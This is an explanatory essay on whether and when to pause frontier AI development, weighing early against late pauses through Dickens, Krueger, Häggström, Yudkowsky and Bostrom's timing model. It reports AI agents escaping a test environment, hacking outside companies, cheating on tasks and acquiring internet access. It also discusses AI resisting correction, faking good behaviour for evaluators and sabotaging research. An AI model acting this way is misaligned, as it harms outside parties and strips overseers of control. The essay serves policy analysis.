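# Whether and when to pause frontier AI development near human-level intelligence, and why some developers oppose slowing down

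## What pausing near human-level AI would mean

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building something stronger. A pause would temporarily stop that work. Companies would stop making their best models more capable, but they could keep running their existing models, and customers could keep using them. Pacing is a milder measure in which a company or government deliberately limits how fast capabilities advance.

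People who want a pause or a slowdown mostly want time. Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, remains an open research problem, and laws and institutions change more slowly than the models do. The worry is strongest about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, so progress accelerates. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly overtake human intelligence. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the piece in June 2026. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point and that reaching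 it was not inevitable, but that the company was already handing a growing share of AI development to AI.

### What would stop

A developer can train a stronger model, use it for AI research, and release it to the public. A rule against one of these activities does not restrict the other two.

Proposals for a pause usually target training. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project dated August 2026, describes a simple version in which the government orders companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Some progress would continue, since companies could prepare training data ahead of time and engineers could still find cheaper ways to run the existing models. The group's pacing proposal also limits how companies use their computing power, but less strictly. Companies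 might have to give 70% to customers and 25% to safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, leaving 5% for capability research, which makes them stronger. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, so it would make companies publish what they do with the safety share instead of asking a regulator to separate safety research from capability research.

Another rule would let training continue but restrict what the trained model may do. Under one version from the AI Futures Project, a company could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training the model at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each new model before the company used it to help develop the next one. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage the research or shape the next model to its own ends.

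Blocking release does the least to slow capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release, as Business Today reported in *Sam Altman reacts to Elon Musk and other tech experts' letter* (2023). Such a delay gives testers time but doesn't limit what the company trains next. It also doesn't stop the laboratory's own staff from using the model. Anthropic's researchers were already working with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the company had still not released it when it disclosed the model's hacking abilities on 7 April. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was therefore not proposing a pause in training when he argued in June that government should have legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous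 AI* (2026).

### Why "human level" is not one line

Anyone who wants to stop AI development near human level has to say which abilities they mean. Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and supervising training, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run and what the results show. By their account, Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing which goals are worth pursuing. A single "human level" would have to average over that gap, and people who set the threshold in different places are often talking about different abilities.

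The earliest candidate is an AI that automates software engineering, which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. Its practical test is whether a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because the test only compares these two losses, the engineers could still be contributing something when it is met.

An AI that automates AI research has to do more than write code. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the matching milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. Research taste means skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A laboratory that can code any experiment in minutes still needs this skill, because its computing power is limited and it must choose which experiments to run. The time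 between automated coding and automated research therefore depends on how much limited computing power slows the work, how good the AI's research taste already is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly that taste improves.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a looser test in his spring 2026 forecast, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His test is "AI R&D parity", the point at which the leading company would be better off losing every human in AI research and development than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for a stricter version in which losing all those people would slow the work by only about 5%.

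The most demanding of the three is top-expert-dominating AI, the AI Futures Project's name for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines superintelligence as a still more capable system, whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Pauses tied to each of these would start at different times. The dates below are medians or central estimates from different forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra (as cited by Greenblatt) and the evaluation nonprofit METR, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

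| A pause would begin when AI | Forecast |
|---|---|
| automates software engineering | 2027 to 2030, depending on the forecaster (AI Futures Project) |
| automates AI research | early 2030 (Cotra), early 2031 (Redwood Research), about 2032 (METR) |
| beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work | around mid-2034, as implied by Greenblatt's medians (Redwood Research) |

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI. Both sets of dates therefore largely exclude the effect of a deliberate slowdown.

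The spacing in the table also overstates the likely wait between milestones. Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. Each milestone has some chance of arriving very late, and because one delay can follow another, the later median moves further out. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project estimates that going from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI would take a year and a half at full speed. Most of the self-accelerating research would happen during that period, so a pause at the start would come before the acceleration had gone far, but one at the end would come after AI had done the work that people wanted time to prepare for.

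Forecasts like these change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. This is a good reason to tie a pause to a capability rather than a date, although someone then has to recognise the capability when it arrives.

### Whether, when and with whom

A person can believe that AI development will eventually have to stop and still oppose stopping this year. In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one writer wanted to slow AI down immediately but thought the most important pause would come later, when the next model would be powerful enough to "obsolete humans entirely".

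A pause could cover one company, all the companies in one country, or laboratories in several countries. Favaro and Clark note that a single company could pause immediately, but they expect this to do little beyond changing which company leads. The coordinated pause they have in mind needs several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already order its own companies to pace development with little setup time, and would prefer to extend the arrangement to other countries as early as possible. How much room a country has to act alone depends on its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present level.

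A pause also needs a way to end. Favaro and Clark ask that any credible plan specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. A pause can end after a fixed period or when certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, has proposed both. Its 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

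### The 2023 letter and the developers' answers

The institute published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and inclusive of every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The protocols were to be strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

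The signatories wanted researchers to keep working on the safety and reliability of existing systems, and said they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general. They also wrote "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's own statement in February that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit the growth of their computing power.

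By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and the total later reached 31,810. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. There was less support from inside the companies, though The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Stability AI's co-founder Emad Mostaque and three DeepMind researchers had signed.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. Pichai supported regulation and thought the spirit of the open letter calling for a pause was good, but he was concerned about who would join. Asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments.

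Altman agreed with parts of the letter but said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, and that the letter left out safety issues in what the company was building on top of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. His remark about GPT-5 exposed a weakness in the request, because the only company the limit clearly applied to was not training a model larger than GPT-4. Planned Obsolescence had pointed out that almost no other laboratory could have trained one within six months anyway.

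In May 2023 Altman did sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. It also did not call for any halt to AI development. The six months passed without an agreed pause.

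### The question returns in 2026

Three years later the companies raised the subject again, because AI was now doing much of their work. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now wrote most of the code that major AI companies used. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark said he expected AI progress to speed up in the coming years. He and Favaro argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

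On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Soon afterwards, he told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development. At the time, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies were petitioning Washington to support an international means of pacing AI.

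People now take four positions on whether to pause or slow frontier AI development. Some want to pause it now. Others want to pause it only when AI comes close to matching human experts, especially at AI research. Several leading developers want to slow progress without stopping it. Some developers oppose any coordinated slowdown by companies or countries.

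## The case for pausing as soon as possible

People who want to pause AI later usually think that AI will not be catastrophically dangerous until it reaches human level, and expect human-level AI to help with safety research. Even if they are right about both, their plan could fail, because companies and governments would also have to be able to stop at that point. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that stopping would be harder then than now.

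Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and effective altruism, published the post in July 2026 to add to researcher Katja Grace's short case for an early pause. He counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. He expects even an early pause to be hard, since countries would have to agree on it and then work out how to carry it out. He gives four arguments that pausing later would be harder.

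### Money and alarm

An AI that can do most jobs would be extremely valuable, so pausing then would cost its owners far more than pausing today, and their lobbyists would fight it harder. A commenter under Dickens's post asked how a stock market listing would affect this. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), Anthropic was due to list on 19 November. If a listed company announced a pause, its share price would probably fall the same day.

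Events since 2023 fit this argument only in part. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, the companies had much less money at stake than they have now, and they still did not agree to stop. Pichai objected that others would carry on, which is a problem at any level of profit. By September 2026 the financial stakes were much higher, yet Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the past few months had convinced him that developers must slow down. Alarm about AI can grow along with the financial stakes, and Dickens's argument works only if the stakes grow faster.

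Dickens himself gives a reason to doubt that it will. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, their anger might create enough political will to outweigh the industry's incentive to continue. He hopes this happens soon but doesn't see it as a reason to wait. Governments have turned against a large industry before. In Germany, opposition to nuclear power rose from 31% to 73% in the year after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023, at an estimated cost of €18 billion to €250 billion. But the accident helped a policy that other people had already prepared. German campaigners had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had passed a law to phase it out.

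Voters who lose their jobs may also ask for something other than a pause, such as a ban on using AI in certain occupations. That would protect those jobs but still let companies train stronger models.

### Help with safety research

People who would delay the pause want to use it to do safety research with strong AI. Dickens answers that any AI smart enough to speed up safety research is also smart enough to speed up capability research, and he expects it to be better at capability research. Capability gains are easy to measure, and AI does best on tasks where success is easy to measure. Recent models have improved more at mathematics and coding than at writing or philosophy. Favaro and Clark describe Claude as better at running experiments than at choosing goals, which supports Dickens's view, at least if safety research depends heavily on judgement.

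If every leading company has really stopped capability research, it doesn't matter how much better their AI is at that work than at safety research, and any help with safety is a gain. The imbalance does harm before the pause, because the same models shorten the time left to prepare. It also does harm during the pause if anyone cheats.

Dickens thinks a later pause would be easier to cheat on, because AI research that once needed a team of PhDs might need only one person in a garage with the latest model, and inspectors would have more trouble finding it. He doesn't discuss computing power, which would still limit that person. A lone researcher would have to run experiments and train the new model, and frontier training takes large numbers of chips that a government can track. This protection weakens as researchers learn to reach the same ability with less computing power, and strong AI would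 help them do so. Inspectors who start later would therefore have to look for smaller projects.

### Who would decide to stop

Some people want a careful company to stay ahead for as long as possible, then use its lead for safety work at the last minute, when its AI can help most. Dickens doubts that the company's leaders would judge the risk sensibly at that point, because they would have a strong incentive to believe the danger was small. They would certainly lose a great deal of profit by stopping, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway. If they continued, they might kill everyone, but they might also avoid disaster.

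Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares this plan with an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering case for winning the AI race. The tone is very different, but he finds the reasoning almost identical: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Any competitor can believe that it is on the good side, so the belief gives none of them a reason to stop.

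OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, that the company gave only a partial account in late July, and that the public learned in August that things were much worse than OpenAI had implied. Dickens would expect a company under commercial pressure to behave like this. But OpenAI also paused training after its agents hacked other companies, so a company can stop, at least once its own systems have done obvious damage.

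David Krueger doubts that company heads will still be able to stop when they want to. He is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about the risks of AI, according to Democracy Now!. In his June 2026 post *Stop AI Now*, he argues that a chief executive who recognises a dangerous model might be too late to act, because the AI might already have escaped. He worries that even if it hadn't, no person or group could halt development, because companies are getting richer, building more data centres and selling AI to a society that increasingly depends on it. He notes that the people building AI already say they would like to slow down if they could.

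A government could solve Krueger's first worry, that executives feel unable to stop because of their rivals, by making everyone stop. The second worry is that an AI copies itself outside the company, after which an order to the company would achieve much less. Only in the second case could a late pause be fatal, and that depends on how capable the escaped system is. OpenAI's agents escaped and did damage, but people regained control.

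### How long it takes to stop

Krueger compares AI to a runaway train, which keeps moving for some time after the driver brakes. He expects that the US government will have to decide to stop, then reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and then bring in the rest of the world. Each step could take a long time. The United States could stop its own companies faster by ordering the few that matter to halt training and settling the details afterwards, but that pause would last only until foreign rivals caught up.

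People who want a pause as soon as possible and people who want to wait until AI nears human level may disagree less than they appear to, because arranging a pause takes time. Dickens admits in a footnote that by the time governments have the political support and the rules for a pause, "as soon as possible" may mean "at human level". According to the earliest forecasts, AI could automate software engineering in 2027. A campaign that starts now and succeeds in three years could produce a pause at about the time advocates of waiting want one. Until then, both groups need people to draft rules, find ways to track chips and open negotiations. They would still disagree about whether to pause earlier if they had the chance.

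Dickens also doubts that a plan made now would survive the arrival of human-level AI. He would expect a technology that could replace human labour, cost less and be copied at will to change society a great deal, in ways he can't predict. Anyone who plans to wait is relying on institutions and voters that may be very different by then. For example, opponents of a pause could use AI to flood public debate with persuasive articles.

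This is the vaguest of his four arguments, because unpredictable change could also help. Governments might gain better ways to check that others had stopped, or the public might become more willing to support a pause. The argument also depends on the threshold for pausing. If the threshold were AI that automates research inside a few companies, a pause could begin before most workplaces had changed much. Dickens's own threshold, an AI that can do most jobs, would probably come after more of the disruption he fears.

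### Driving in fog

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues for stopping rather than slowing down because nobody knows where the danger begins. He used the image of a hidden precipice in *The fog is thick*, a talk from April 2026, and later used it to criticise Amodei's proposal to slow down in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A driver travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog knows that the Grand Canyon is close but not where the edge is. Amodei's proposal is like slowing to about 50 km/h, but Häggström says the driver has to stop.

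Whether he is right depends on how far the driver can see. Braking distance grows with roughly the square of speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 km/h cuts it from around 45 metres to around 14 on a dry road. That would save a driver who can see 20 metres ahead. Häggström's driver can barely see a hand held out in front, so both speeds are too fast. With AI, the braking distance is how much stronger the models become between the decision to stop and the moment work stops. Slower progress shortens that distance, but developers are safe only if they can recognise that a dangerous capability is coming while their models are still further from it than that.

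Amodei hopes to improve the view while still moving, by slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. Häggström thinks the proposed slowdown is far too small for this, and in December he said he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50. Amodei had just announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in capability research. Häggström supposed that, once recursive self-improvement took off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. He also supposed that the company would make no progress during the six waits, which total 84 days.

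Amodei would like the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days per generation, which on the same assumptions would add 12 to 18 months in total. Häggström says Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. The total delay depends heavily on the number of generations, and Häggström thinks six may be far too many.

Krueger gives a reason to think it really is hard to tell how close AI development is to catastrophe. Researchers can predict some measures of AI performance quite well, but those measures don't track what makes a system dangerous, and a better training method could break the trend. He is less certain than Häggström that there is a point at which further development leads to catastrophe, and allows that everything might turn out fine. He thinks the uncertainty is a reason to stop, because waiting until the last moment only works if people know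 where that point is, stop before they reach it, and make sure that nobody removes the means of stopping in the meantime.

The comparison to a driver stopping near a canyon leaves out the disadvantages of a pause. The driver loses a little time and has no rivals, but AI developers who pause could be overtaken by theirs. They will also be no safer when they restart unless they learn something during the pause.

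### A halt with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would not set a date for resuming development. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose what goals a system will have. People can notice and correct mistakes in today's systems, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and be able to prevent it. Its developers would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, without having practised on anything as capable.

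This leads to a very different demand from the one in the 2023 letter. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. A six-month pause makes sense if people know roughly what work remains and can do much of it in that time. Yudkowsky thought the work could easily take 30 years. If he is right, a six-month pause delays the disaster by about six months, and its timing hardly matters. Krueger also objects that a pause by one country expires, and he adds that even solving alignment, as usually understood, may not be enough.

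A halt lasting decades would need much stronger enforcement than a short pause. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that governments would back with force if necessary, somewhat as they do with nuclear weapons. Such a long halt would also delay more of what people hope to gain from AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

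Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, tries to preserve more of AI's benefits during a pause. In *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), he asks everyone building frontier AI to stop now but would keep developing specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also thinks people have barely begun to use existing general models. This would save some of the benefits, but not discoveries that depend on more capable general systems.

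The case for an indefinite halt depends on the claim that people can't learn to control a superintelligence by working with weaker AI. If lessons from weaker systems do carry over, developers could make progress step by step, and a 30-year halt would give up a great deal for little extra safety. Someone who rejects the claim can still favour an early pause for Dickens's reasons, which concern only how hard it will be to stop.

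### What an early pause would use up

The main reply to all these arguments is that companies and governments can pause for only a limited time, so they should save it for when it does the most good. A company that pauses alone uses up its lead, and a government that makes its companies pause uses up some of the public's patience. Either might then be unable to pause when the danger is greatest.

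In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics writer Nicholas Decker argues against pausing now. He expects safety to come from precautions that take time and resources, such as closer monitoring during training and delays when something looks risky. In his view, a company needs to be ahead of its competitors to take these precautions. If the leaders paused now, he thinks, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so the leaders would give up their advantage during a fairly safe period. Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

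An early pause might also give safety researchers too little to work with. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI*, an older post, argues that people who stop before dangerous models exist can only do philosophy. It says they would have to prepare for every conceivable kind of AI and threat, which is impossible, and notes that alignment researchers in the 1990s would not have worked on large language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a late pause over an early one.

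This objection was stronger when the leading models were chatbots. The author proposed a test in which an AI had to find, install and learn the 3D program Blender and then make a sphere, and was fairly sure that no GPT model of the same type would ever pass. AI agents now routinely do tasks like this. In the summer of 2026, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. If development paused today, researchers could study real examples of the behaviour they fear. But they would still lack an AI that could do most of the safety research, which is what advocates of waiting hope to gain.

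Decker's argument about lead applies when a company or country stops alone. If all the leading developers stop together, none falls behind the others. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the proposal that people at AI companies should stop work now, whatever their competitors do, and warn the public. His post *Against SURA* set off much of this debate in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

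Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that even a company pausing alone could limit its losses. He would have the company stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else followed. It would risk part of its lead for a chance at a wider pause. Irving doesn't think companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because a company that made this promise would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had met its condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

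A pause could reduce or increase the political will for another one. If governments paused AI and nothing terrible happened, voters might decide that the warnings had been false and refuse to do it again, particularly if the pause had hurt the economy or let China catch up. Those who want to pause early expect support to grow instead. Many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible, and a successful one would show them otherwise. It would also leave governments with inspectors, legal powers and experience to use the next time.

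The Covid pandemic gives some evidence for each view. Governments learned how to develop and distribute vaccines very quickly, but many people came out of the lockdowns less willing to accept another. A pause on frontier training would disturb daily life much less than a lockdown did, because people could keep using the AI they already had. The strongest backlash would probably come from the companies and their investors, and if Dickens is right, they will have more money at stake later.

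## The case for waiting until AI is close to human level

People who favour a late pause often accept that it would be harder to arrange than an early one, but they expect a month without capability research to do far more good when AI is near human level than before then.

The summer of 2026 gave some support to their belief that weak models can't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe, and in September he worried that one might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the misbehaviour appeared before models could do great harm with it, but researchers would have only about a year to study it while mistakes do little damage.

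### Time that nobody could use

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are far more useful to study, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore wants to slow down now, well before many advocates of a late pause would stop development.

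Amodei's question is a good one for laboratory research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted developers and outside experts to agree on safety protocols and audits. Developers and experts could have started on that with the models available then. Amodei himself says that society needs more time for public deliberation, which was also true in 2023. But governments didn't need a pause to begin deliberating, and they have had more than three years since then.

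### The surgical pause

In the autumn of 2023 Ben West, of the Center for Effective Altruism, hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander summarised it in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so companies might make one large jump at the end instead of several small steps that they could learn from. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and so to fall behind.

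A "surgical pause", as Alexander calls it, is meant to get more from a six-month pause by starting it just before someone builds a dangerous system, because alignment researchers work better when they have more advanced AI to experiment on. The pause's length should depend on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, Alexander suggests, the right pause would last 1.9999 years. The leading laboratory could in theory pause alone, though an agreement with others would allow more time.

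Participants in the debate disagreed about how useful early safety research is. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that armchair research had led the field into dead ends that still confused people. Her side cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Alexander concluded that the book had some useful theory, but that most of its practical speculation now seemed outdated. His assessment supports waiting for better models to study, but it doesn't show that the early work was useless.

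Alexander admits that developers might not know when they are close to dangerous AI, or how far behind their rivals are. Advocates of a surgical pause answer that developers should be conservative about both, stopping a little early and resuming before they have used up their lead. That is reasonable for a company with a two-year lead, but one with a three-month lead would have very little room for error.

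### Bostrom's sum

Alexander's pause lasts until a rival is about to catch up. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should want to wait if they could choose the date freely. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like a dangerous heart operation than Russian roulette, because the patient may die in surgery but will also die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

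His calculation counts only people who are alive today. He takes their average remaining life expectancy as 40 years, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth and the median age. After a successful launch of superintelligence, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

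(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends on how large the benefit is assumed to be. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%, or at 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. The calculation also assumes that people must launch superintelligence now or never.

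### How long to wait

Safety research can reduce the risk while people wait, but some of those people will die before the launch. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. As a simplified illustration, ignore the value of the years before the launch, since they are few compared with 1,400. Let P be the risk of catastrophe at launch and r the yearly rate at which research reduces it, as a proportion of what remains. Waiting a little longer improves a person's chance of living through a successful launch as long as

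r × P > 0.025 × (1 − P).

The left side is the risk that another year of research would remove. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well. If P starts at 20% and r is 0.3, waiting is worthwhile for about 3.2 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7.7%. If r is 3, waiting is worthwhile for only about one year and the risk at launch is 0.8%, so faster research makes the wait shorter and the launch safer.

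Bostrom's own formula includes the years before the launch and gives similar results. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula in the paper's appendix.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
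| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Very slow safety research can justify launching AI immediately, because people would die waiting for a small reduction in risk. For example, if the risk of extinction is 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, launching today maximizes life expectancy.

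Bostrom then discounts the future by 3% a year, doubles the quality of life after the launch, and assumes that people value an extra year less when they already have many. With a starting risk of 50% that research halves every year, the wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years as he adds these changes. If the same starting risk falls by only 1% a year, the answer varies much more. Discounting changes it from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years, doubling the quality of life changes it back, and the last adjustment makes it 4.4 years. Anyone who expects slow progress on safety therefore has little reason to trust a particular number from this model.

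The figure of 1,400 years matters much less, because a life of 10,000 years would give almost the same waits. But a much smaller benefit does change the waits. In the illustration with a 20% risk and r at 0.3, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 6.8 years if success adds only 20 years of life.

### Before and after AGI exists

So far the model would justify waiting at any time. Bostrom's case for a late pause also assumes that safety research will go much faster once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. He doesn't define AGI precisely or separate it sharply from superintelligence. In Phase 1, before anyone has built AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods that might carry over. He assumes this work reduces the risk by 5% or 10% a year.

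Phase 2 is a deliberate delay between having AGI and deploying it widely. Researchers can now examine the real system, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems. The table lists his rates for Phase 2 and shows how they would change a 20% risk.

| Time since AGI arrived | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
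|---|---|---|
| first 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| next 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 8.1% (at 5%) |
| afterwards | 2% | falls very slowly |

If AGI existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause at these rates would be 1.3 years, exactly as long as the fast progress lasts. For a 5% risk it would be 3.6 months, and for a 1% risk it would be best not to pause. Even for a 50% risk, the best pause would be only 1.3 years if progress then dropped to 5% a year, and launching after that pause would still carry about a 26% chance of killing everyone.

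The windfall is smaller than the name suggests, since it takes 1.3 years to cut the risk roughly in half. Bostrom also chose the rates from his sense of how research usually goes, without measurements. Dickens, who expects strong AI to help capability research more than safety research, would presumably choose lower ones. If researchers made no faster progress with AGI than without it, a month of waiting after it arrived would reduce the risk by the same proportion as a month before, and this argument for pausing late would no longer hold.

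Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how quickly AGI arrives. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and research reduces it by 10% a year outside the period of fast progress. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and launch 6.3 years from now. If people can bring AGI forward, the best plan is to launch about 4.1 years from now. At Bostrom's rates, the earlier launch has a risk of about 20%, compared with about 15% for the later one, and is better only because fewer people die before it.

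In other scenarios, hurrying to AGI leaves more time to use the windfall before launch. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It goes further than delaying a pause, because it gives people a reason to speed up now. But he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date much, since it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He thinks company leaders and governments may have more control over the pause that follows.

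### Letting tests decide

Setting the length of a pause in advance makes sense only if people know the risk when the pause begins. In a later version of the model, they know only that the new system's initial risk is one of seven equally likely levels, from 1% to 99%. Each time research reduces the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. They launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones.

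Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. If AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 10% a year, tests raise the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI already exists and the later rate of risk reduction is 10% a year, tests cut the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. They still help in that case because developers no longer spend years delaying systems that were fairly safe from the start.

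Bostrom concedes that the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and that they are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. He also assumes that dangerous systems fail the tests more often. But Alexander's account of the 2023 debate describes the worry that an AI with other goals might deliberately behave well in front of regulators. The most dangerous system might then pass most easily, and each pass would give its developers false confidence.

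### Keeping the finished system contained

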